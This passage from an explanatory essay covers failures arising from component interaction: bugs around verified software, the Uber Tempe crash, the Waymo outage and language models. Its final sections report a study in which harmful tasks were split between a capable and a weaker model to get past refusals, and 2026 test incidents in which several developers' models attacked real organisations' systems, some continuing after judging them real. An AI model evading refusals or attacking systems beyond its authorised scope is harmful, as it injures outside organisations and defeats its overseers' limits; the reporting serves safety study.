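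The tool bugs affected the proofs rather than the running servers. IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, read the verifier's output to see whether a program had passed. When the prover crashed, the output listed the number of errors found and reported the crash on a later line. NuBuild stopped reading after the error count, which did not include the crash, so it accepted every program, including those that asserted something false. The prover crashed because the developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

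One of the specification bugs is disputed. IronFleet's code ignored duplicate requests so that each request took effect only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca's team disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the feature part of what they had promised, and they added a comment to the code saying so. Someone building an application on IronFleet could reasonably have expected that guarantee.

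### What the proofs achieved

Fonseca's team searched for protocol bugs over more than eight months and found none in the verified systems. When they sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, they found at least one protocol bug in each and 12 in total. They attribute the difference to redundancy, because a verified part can violate a proved property only if its programmers make a mistake and the specification or verifier also has a mistake that happens to hide it.

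The team did not compare total bug counts, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many users. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objected that verification should be compared with other ways of checking software at the same cost. The study did not make that comparison, so it can't show whether the effort would have been better spent on testing.

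Much of a deployed system lies outside the protocol. Of the 555 bugs in the sample, 12 (about 2 percent) were in the protocol and 390 (about 70 percent) were in storage and management tools. A protocol bug may well do more harm than a typical bug in a management tool, but a perfect proof of the protocol would have prevented only a small share of the reported bugs.

The most practical result was that the faults were concentrated in a few hundred lines of code around the proofs. The team built a testing kit for those parts that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. One of its tests gives the verifier a program that should fail verification and checks that the verifier rejects it. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no bugs in its connecting code.

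An earlier study found a similar pattern in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs across 11 compilers, including CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning.

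CompCert mistranslated this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so −1 is smaller and the function should return 1. CompCert's version returned 0, which is the answer if the computer treats −1 as an unsigned number, 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, the part that first processes the C text.

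Two other bugs involved a number outside the range allowed in a PowerPC instruction. CompCert put −44,432 in a 16-bit field, which holds values from −32,768 to 32,767. CompCert's developers had left this limit out of their formal description of the processor because they assumed that the assembler, the next tool in the chain, would catch such values, and it did.

In every compiler except CompCert, Yang's team found bugs in the middle stage, where the compiler rearranges a program to make it faster. They tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and by early 2011 its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could find no wrong translations. CompCert's main developer had responded to the early bug reports partly by verifying more of the front end.

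Later tests reflected less well on CompCert, but the faults they found were milder. Replying to Regehr in *Trust, But Verify*, a CompCert developer wrote that the tests had exposed "nasty missing cases" that made the compiler stop with an internal error. This is inconvenient for the user, but much safer than silently producing a wrong program.

### A new count in cryptographic libraries

The closest recent equivalent to Fonseca's count is in cryptography. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries maintained by the company Cryspen, which the paper calls CE Labs. Nine were in unverified code. One of these, a byte-order error, caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, according to Kobeissi. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant, a missing mathematical step and a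 false proof. By April 2026, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) put the total at 16 across six Cryspen projects. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, so the second count is not independent.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who has worked on both libcrux and the older library HACL\*, gives Cryspen's side of the argument in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He agrees that verified libraries have bugs and that users must trust the proof tools, compilers and unverified code. In defense of verification, he points to the record of HACL\*, which Firefox and Linux use. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified code, from which their tools generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly. They also wrote 1,800 lines of unverified C to connect it to different platforms. In nine years, they twice found errors in the specifications, while users more often reported bugs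 in the unverified part. Bhargavan argues that verification lets reviewers concentrate on a much smaller area without worrying about subtle mathematical errors in the rest.

He described two recent libcrux bugs, both in unverified code, one of which he had written. He added that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) disputed this the same day and complained that Cryspen had blocked its GitHub account and closed its proposed fixes.

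The disagreement depends partly on whether "verified code" includes the specification. A program can have the right constant even if its specification has the wrong one. But then the program does not match its specification, and a genuine proof that it does should have been impossible. Users can't rely on the proof whether the program's constant is right or wrong. The four errors therefore weaken Bhargavan's claim about libcrux, though they do not contradict the HACL\* record. Kobeissi found the same types of boundary failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but reports that the two projects managed and documented them differently.

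Cryspen's tools translate a program from the language Rust into F\*, a language for proofs, and the proof is about the translation. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) argues that the translation can distort behavior that matters for security, in which case the proof would be about a slightly different program.

### Programs and proofs written by language models

Language models have made proofs much faster to write. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes using a model to produce a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about 96 hours, when a comparable proof had taken several months by hand. A Microsoft team used models to verify about 50 standard algorithms, with more than 100,000 lines of proof, in a few weeks. People can't carefully read that much proof, so they rely even more on having proved the right statement and on the checker being sound.

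A well-documented example is lean-zip, a file compression program. Kim Morrison, a developer of the proof language Lean, built it with Anthropic's Claude Code in about two months and 660 sessions, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). One of its main theorems states that, for any data under 1 gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. Two programs that merely copied their input would also satisfy that theorem, but the project has further proofs about the compression format.

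*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post, describes an attempt to break a program verified in Lean. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not give up early because it knew the code was verified, then had it search for bugs. After more than 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two bugs outside it.

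The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. It computes that sum as a 64-bit number, which starts again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if a program asks for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the result is 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read far more data into them. A 156-byte file with a false size in its header could trigger this.

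The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which used the size given in a file's header without checking it. A tiny file whose header gave a size in exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about the archive reader. The author considered the robustness of the verified code the more remarkable finding, and the numbers support that, although fuzzing is better at finding crashes than wrong answers.

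Models can also prove the wrong statement. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that a model may replace the original problem with an easier one without showing that the two are equivalent. The checker will correctly accept the easier proof, so somebody still has to read what the theorem claims.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, and the proof checker Lean accepted it because of a bug in Lean itself. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the kernel, the small program that checks every proof, had skipped a check on certain definitions. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers produced a fix an hour after receiving the report. A few days earlier, they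 had fixed a different kernel bug that a researcher found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026).

The usual safeguard is a second checker, written independently. Lean (2026) argues that disagreement between such checkers exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. But the false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker, because it exploited an unrelated bug there. De Moura replies that independent checking still works, since the false disproof needed two different bugs, but that users must keep both checkers up to date. He also expects more such cases (Openwall, 2026).

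A third flaw was a mismatch between a function's logical definition and its compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For a request for one byte at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gave an empty result, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean has an option that lets a proof use the results of compiled code. This made it possible to prove that the same extracted part was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, including this extra assumption, so a careful reader could have spotted the trick. The mismatch also matters for honest programs, because a developer could prove a program correct using the logical definition and then run the compiled version,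 which behaved differently.

### Which of these were component interaction cases

The researchers found most of these faults by testing, so they are flaws rather than accidents. Most are plain defects in an unverified part. Lean's runtime should never reserve 23 bytes for a larger request, whatever program makes it. CompCert's front end mistranslated C, NuBuild treated a crash as a success, and Lean's kernel accepted a false proof. Correcting the defective part was enough to fix each one.

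Chapar's duplicate update is harder to classify, for much the same reason as the touchdown software on Mars Polar Lander. The network protocol was allowed to duplicate packets, but the verified algorithm was correct for a network that did not. The connecting code failed if it was required to hide this difference. Chapar's developers replied that consistency holds as long as communication has the properties written into their formal model. This suggests that the requirement was written down, so the bug was a defect in the connecting code.

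The clearest case of a failure caused by component interaction is a crash in Verdi. When a server returned after being offline, the leading server listed the entries that server had missed. The function that built the list came from verified code and contained no logical error, but it called itself once for every entry, and each call used more of the memory that the computer sets aside for unfinished calls. If the returning server was more than 500,000 requests behind, that memory ran out and the leader crashed. The returning server could then crash the next leader in the same way, until the whole system was down.

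No component violated its specification, because Verdi's proof did not cover memory use and nothing guaranteed that the computer had unlimited memory. A system built to survive server crashes also has to handle a server that comes back far behind the others. Fonseca and colleagues thought the bug would be hard to fix, since the developers would have to reason about memory at the stage where verified code becomes a running program. IronFleet's developers had dealt with a simpler limit of this kind by proving that every message would fit in a network packet, but the proof required them to restrict how much data the system could hold.

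## Driverless cars: the Tempe death (2018) and the San Francisco power cut (2025)

The crash in Verdi happened only because a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. Driverless cars face difficult conditions far more often, because people cross roads away from crosswalks and traffic lights lose power. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the street, some in the way of firefighters. The Tempe crash involved one car and its driver. In San Francisco, each car apparently did roughly what its designers intended, and the trouble came from the number of cars.

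### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 travelling at 39 mph hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at a point with no crosswalk. An experimental driving system fitted by Uber was controlling the car. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The first detection came from radar, and the labels after it came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

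| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the Volvo |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
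| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the Volvo's lane; system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane; too late to steer around her |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | System sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Safety driver turns the wheel |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its label, such as following the lane for a vehicle. When the label changed, the system discarded the earlier positions and usually treated the object as standing still. If the new label lasted for a moment, the system predicted that Herzberg would travel along the left lane like traffic, but in either case it did not predict that she would cross the road.

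Predicting by type makes sense because cars, bicycles and people move differently. Similarly, the designers may have discarded the history because a path predicted for a car is a poor guide once the object turns out to be a bicycle. But Herzberg's position did not depend on her label. By the NTSB's measurements, she was about 10 feet from the median when the radar detected her and about 20 feet from it 1.7 seconds later. A straight line through those two points would have put her in the Volvo's lane about 1.6 seconds before the impact, and the system could have calculated this with almost 4 seconds left.

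Even the correct label might not have been enough. The system never gave pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only while it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian. The report attributes the wrong labels to the missing crosswalk in one place, but elsewhere says the crosswalk affected only the predicted path. Either way, the design relied on an assumption about where people cross that Uber knew was false. The company trained its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

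### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, which would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. They had some reason to worry about sudden stops, because other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous year and a half, though the NTSB does not say that needless braking caused any of those collisions.

The engineers therefore limited the system's braking to 7 meters per second squared, and the rate at which the braking could increase to 5 meters per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the system held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The safety driver could take over during that second but received no alert to do so. If the danger remained, the system braked up to its limits only when this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded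 an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

The one-second delay began 1.2 seconds before the impact, but removing the delay alone would not have saved Herzberg. Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 meters away when the delay began. Police tests found that the Volvo could brake at an average of about 9 meters per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 meters if the brakes had acted instantly. But under Uber's limits, the braking needed 1.4 seconds to build up to its maximum. By a rough calculation, a car braking within those limits from the start of the emergency would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph.

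The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and that the brakes were not able to prioritize one of two conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo had an interest in the result, its simulations assumed ideal sensors, and the car was traveling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the pedestrian feature was meant to work. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, provided better evidence. On a closed course, it drove the same model at the speed of the Tempe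 crash toward a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

### The safety driver

These choices all depended on the person in the driver's seat. Uber required her to watch the road, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and not use her phone. Instead, she was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

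She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let drivers note unusual events, but its records contain no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. It calculated that full braking about 2 seconds before impact would have stopped the car in time, and the stopping distance above suggests that braking slightly later would also have worked.

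By the definition used here, the driver failed, because she broke explicit rules of her role. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed three contributing factors at Uber, which it traced to a poor safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers, and a lack of measures against automation complacency (people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely goes wrong). It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing of the road after taking drugs that can impair judgment.

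Uber had made the driver's failure more likely and harder to catch. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with the tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

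In the formula S, D ⊢ R, the requirement R was that the car not hit people. It depended on the domain assumption D that the driver would see any hazard the software mishandled and react in time. The one-second delay, the disabled Volvo brakes and the weak path prediction were each tolerable only while that assumption held. Research on complacency finds that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail, so the assumption becomes less reliable as the software improves.

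It is less clear whether the perception software failed. The car recorded no sensor or system failures, and the NTSB described the wrong labels as a functional limitation of a system still in development, a type of problem covered by the vehicle standard ISO 21448. The software failed if its specification required it to recognize every pedestrian. But specifications for learned classifiers more often set an acceptable error rate, and one misidentified person isn't enough to show whether the software met it. The path prediction and the delay worked as designed, and the brakes were disabled on purpose.

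Uber changed nearly all of this before it resumed testing in December 2018. The system now kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked without delay even if it could only soften the impact. Uber moved its radar to another frequency and left Volvo's automatic braking on. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

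### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday before Christmas. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and people posted videos of driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

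Waymo published an explanation three days later, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Occasionally, a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm that its choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections on the day of the power cut, but so many sent requests at about the same time that the staff fell behind, and some cars stood in traffic waiting for an answer. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was new, and said they had worked well in smaller outages.

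At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages, The Voice of San Francisco reported, and a spokesperson said that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., about half the number of stoppages. The stoppage count covered stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA) gives a total of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure seems to count stoppages rather than cars.

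The reported harm was obstruction, and none of these accounts mentions an injury. SFCTA lists at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The mayor's messages to Waymo's chief executive, which the San Francisco Chronicle obtained and Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reprinted, give some of the times. At 4 p.m., Waymo told the newspaper that it was still operating. At 5:46 p.m., the mayor wrote that a car was blocking a fire truck from an active fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. The chief executive first confirmed in writing at 8:24 p.m. that the reported locations were clear. She said staff had cleared them before 7 p.m.

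### Many copies, one queue

Each car's program relied on somebody answering its request quickly. This was reasonable for one car, but how quickly the answer came depended on what all the other cars were doing.

A simple model shows how suddenly the waiting can start. Suppose N cars are in the area, and each drives for T minutes between requests. An assistant needs s minutes to deal with a request, and c assistants are on duty. A car that waits W minutes for an assistant completes one cycle of driving, waiting and getting an answer in T + W + s minutes, so the fleet sends N / (T + W + s) requests per minute. The assistants can answer at most c / s per minute. When they are all busy, the two rates are equal, which gives:

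**W = N × s / c − T − s**

If the result is negative, the assistants can keep up and cars hardly wait. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and the company also serves other cities. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many it has per car. The figures below are therefore invented, with 35 assistants on duty and 2 minutes per request:

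| Situation | Cars (N) | Minutes between requests (T) | Average wait (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 400 | 120 | Almost none |
| Small outage | 100 | 5 | Almost none |
| Large outage | 400 | 5 | About 16 minutes |

The cars in the small outage and the large one run the same program, and each sends requests equally often. Only the number of cars differs, and a car's specification need not include that number. The small outage is also consistent with Waymo's remark that the checks had worked before.

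Requests for help usually have unrelated causes, so a few assistants can serve many cars. During the power cut, hundreds of cars running the same software met the same unusual condition on the same evening. Human drivers also hesitate at dark traffic lights, but they don't all depend on one office for an answer.

The real delays may have been worse than a staff shortage would explain. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that handling the queue poorly could make delays spiral. In the videos, some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant might have to release one particular car before the rest could move. He thought this would be difficult for a system that treats every car as independent. Smith called these ideas speculation and wrote them before Waymo explained the backlog.

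Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the San Francisco incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. The evidence supports him, though most of it comes from Waymo. The traffic lights had failed, but Waymo had designed its cars to handle that. Waymo's emergency hotline is a stronger candidate for a component failure. City staff called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. A city supervisor contrasted this with the 30-second response that state law requires, although it is unclear whether that rule already applied in December.

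### What Waymo and the regulators did next

Waymo's product director said at the hearing that the company can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to Wang. This reduces the number of requests without adding people to answer them. The company also said it had trained its hotline staff further and created a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

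Two state agencies, the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission, regulate robotaxis, and the city has no power to do so. Both agencies said they were looking into the outage. The Department of Motor Vehicles was also drafting rules for remote drivers, according to *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report published in Cyprus Mail. In the same report, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for federal rules requiring back-up remote staff. Neither state agency appears to have published findings on the outage by late November 2026.

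Regulators have since acted on other problems. In July 2026, the federal regulator wrote to driverless-car companies about vehicles that drove through emergency scenes and obstructed ambulances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). In November, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after its cars' encounters with construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Six days later, Waymo suspended its San Francisco service before a series of storms. Its cars had caused traffic backups during flooding the week before, according to Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026).

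### What tests of one car could have shown

Tests of a single car could have exposed most of the software's weaknesses in Tempe. An engineer could have sent a dummy with a bicycle across a test track at night and watched the software change its labels, discard the history and leave the brakes off. Uber ran a similar test in simulation after the crash. The simulated car, using software from September 2018, recognized Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber's fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times before the crash, but this driving revealed the danger less clearly, because a safety driver who takes over in time also prevents the crash that would have exposed the fault.

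A test of the car would have shown much less about the driver. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and earned a performance award a few months earlier. Her inattention might have appeared only over many quiet hours alone in the car, which Uber's cameras were already recording.

In San Francisco, a test of one car at a dark traffic light would probably have gone well. The car would have stopped, sent a request if necessary, received an answer and driven on. Testing one car at a time at every intersection in the city would have given the same result. Only a drill or simulation with several hundred simultaneous requests, or a calculation like the one above using Waymo's real figures, would have revealed the delay.

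The new outage message covers only dark traffic lights. An earthquake could also make many cars request help at once, and Koopman told Reuters that regulators should now require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake.

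## Language models that pass their own tests and cause harm in combination

Testing one robotaxi could not have revealed a delay that depended on hundreds of others. Developers of language models have a similar problem, because they usually test each model by itself, but people use it alongside other models and tools. In 2024, three researchers deliberately combined models and got harmful results far more often than they did from the same models alone. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organizations during security tests that should have had no connection to the internet.

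### A capable model and a willing one

Companies train their most capable models to refuse harmful requests. Weaker models that anyone can download often refuse less, but they may lack the skill to do much damage. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, of the University of California, Berkeley, tested in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) whether someone could get around these limits by splitting a task between the two. Many harmful tasks have a hard part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful. The capable model does the hard part, which it has no reason to refuse, and the weaker model does the rest.

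Each task in their largest experiment was to write code that did a useful job but contained a deliberate security flaw. There were 300 tasks, with three possible flaws for each of 100 programming problems. The capable models were three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3, of which Opus was the strongest. The weaker ones were five models from Meta and the French company Mistral AI. OpenAI's GPT-4, which was not under test, judged whether each program worked and had the flaw.

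The researchers also tried each model alone, either asking for the flawed program in a single request or splitting the task as they had for the pair but giving both parts to the same model. The second condition was needed to tell whether the pair succeeded because there were two models or just because the task came in smaller pieces.

| Weaker model | Alone, one request | Alone, task split | Paired with Claude 3 Opus |
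|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus scored 0 percent alone in both conditions. Llama 2 70B gives the clearest result, since it also did poorly alone, but together the two models succeeded on more than 40 percent of the tasks. The two Mistral AI models completed about a quarter of the tasks without help, so it's hard to call them safe. Mixtral's six-point gain with Opus could be due to chance.

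Other tasks showed a similar pattern. On 130 requests for hacking programs, Mixtral succeeded 10.8 percent of the time alone and 21.5 percent of the time with Opus. Opus alone never exceeded 1.5 percent. On three sets of requests for explicit images, the best single model succeeded between 2 and 12 percent of the time, and the pair succeeded between 14 and 54 percent of the time.

The success rates are uncertain, because one language model wrote the programming tasks and another graded the results. The researchers judged that hiring security experts for 12,000 outputs would be too expensive. They also did not try hard to break the capable models' refusals directly. Doing so might have worked better on some tasks than combining models. All the models are long out of date, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its present size.

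The paper's notation helps to show what "safe" meant here. Let r(o) = 1 if an output o is harmful and 0 otherwise, and let m(x) be what model m produces from prompt x. A developer might require:

- For every prompt x, r(m(x)) = 0.

Opus could perfectly follow a rule against harmful output and still contribute to the harm, because everything it wrote was harmless. The weaker model broke the rule at the last step, when its prompt included Opus's work. It had looked safe only because no prompt in the single-model tests contained that much help.

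The rule is also too strict. A program that copies its input would break the rule, since a user could paste in something harmful and get it back. A usable specification would have to state how much help a prompt may contain, and that depends on which other models people have. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing a model after its release, because every new model creates new combinations.

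This was misuse rather than an accident, because somebody has to want the harmful result. Opus did not fail by any reasonable specification. Whether the weaker model failed depends on whether its developer required it to refuse such requests.

### Agents that are safe on every input

An agent is a language model that can use software tools, for example to run programs or send messages. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that agents can be unsafe together even if each is safe in a much stronger sense than Llama 2 was. In the paper, a system is unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a program from a list of dangerous ones. An agent is safe in isolation if it never requests one on any input when it runs alone.

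The paper constructs two families of agents, α₁, α₂ and so on, and β₁, β₂ and so on. Each agent is safe in isolation, but a pair is unsafe exactly when the numbers match:

| | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| α₁ | unsafe | safe |
| α₂ | safe | unsafe |

No list of approved agents can therefore solve the problem. Suppose a pair is safe exactly when both agents are on the list. Since α₁ is safe with β₂, and α₂ is safe with β₁, all four agents must be on the list. But α₁ and β₁ are unsafe together, which contradicts the assumption.

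Someone could instead examine the whole group as one larger agent. The paper shows that, for agents with limited resources, a dangerous request either comes within a fixed number of steps or never comes. If that number is N for one agent, it is Nⁿ for n agents, so with N = 1,000, examining a group of three could take a billion steps.

The proof shows that such agents are possible but not that anyone is likely to build them by accident. Measuring how often real agents go wrong in this way is hard. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, warns that people can mistake any failure in such a system for one caused by interaction between agents. It audited 44 evaluations and benchmarks, and its list of open problems includes comparisons that isolate the effect of interaction. The Berkeley experiment made such a comparison by giving the same split task to a single model.

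*Worse Together* (2026) studied agents that serve different people, such as two colleagues whose agents work on the same code or compete for the same computers. It found that giving each person a separate agent can itself worsen results for the group. The paper treats this loss of coordination as a safety risk, though it is far less severe than the catastrophic harm the paper also mentions.

Practical guidance is ahead of the measurements. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing all the agents together, set up as their owner will deploy them, over many rounds of interaction in a controlled environment, because question-and-answer tests will generally miss problems that build up over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for such tests even when each agent has already passed its own. It also calls for tests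 across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure, as San Francisco's robotaxis did.

### Test environments with an open connection

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Worse Together* cites this attack as an example of harm done by a multi-agent system. But breaking out of a test is unsafe even when one agent does it, so the attack alone cannot show that safe agents became unsafe together.

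Anthropic then reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered real systems belonging to three organizations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a seventh run, from January, that this review had missed. All seven runs were in tests built by Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for several AI developers.

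The exercises were standard capture-the-flag challenges. The prompts described a fictional scenario and asked the model to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine. They also told the model that everything was a simulation and, falsely, that it had no internet access. None specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

Everyone involved relied on the environment being sealed. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks so it could measure what the models could do, and it acknowledged that this is safe only inside a contained test. Uber had similarly disabled the Volvo's automatic braking in Tempe and relied on the safety driver. Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with its partner and said that neither company knew about it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the internet access as unintentional.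 In one exercise, the fictional target also had the same name as a real company's website.

The models' written reasoning and actions differed:

| Model | How it described the real systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Part of the exercise | Continued, after failing to exit the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that was part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
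| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation | Continued |
| Internal research model | A copy of the whole internet, and later real | Stopped once it concluded they were real |

Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data, and harmful code that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 outside computers. Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target, which made its exercise impossible. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model tried eight times to exit the task, but the environment gave it no way to do so.

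The same fault affected other developers. OpenAI said Irregular had notified it on 29 July of an incident with its models, which had also received the false statement about internet access. CTV News reported that, according to Meta, a misconfiguration by Irregular had let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a weakness in another company's service.

Google's case happened in May and became public in September. Its Gemini model was looking for information about a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and it entered the systems of three companies in separate runs. "In all three of these instances, the model stopped," a Google vice president said in a statement printed in TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google did not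 consider this misalignment, because the model stopped when it realized what it had done. Google also saw no need to disclose the incidents publicly, since they had not harmed the companies.

Both headlines describe an escape, but Semafor reported that Irregular denied there had been a "sandbox escape". Anthropic's account supports the denial, since its models used a connection that was already open.

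Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, Semafor reported. Google said it had worked with the company on changes to the tests, and Meta said it was investigating. Outsiders can do little to check the fixes. Irregular's post gave no dates and named nobody responsible for the fixes, and one critic told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

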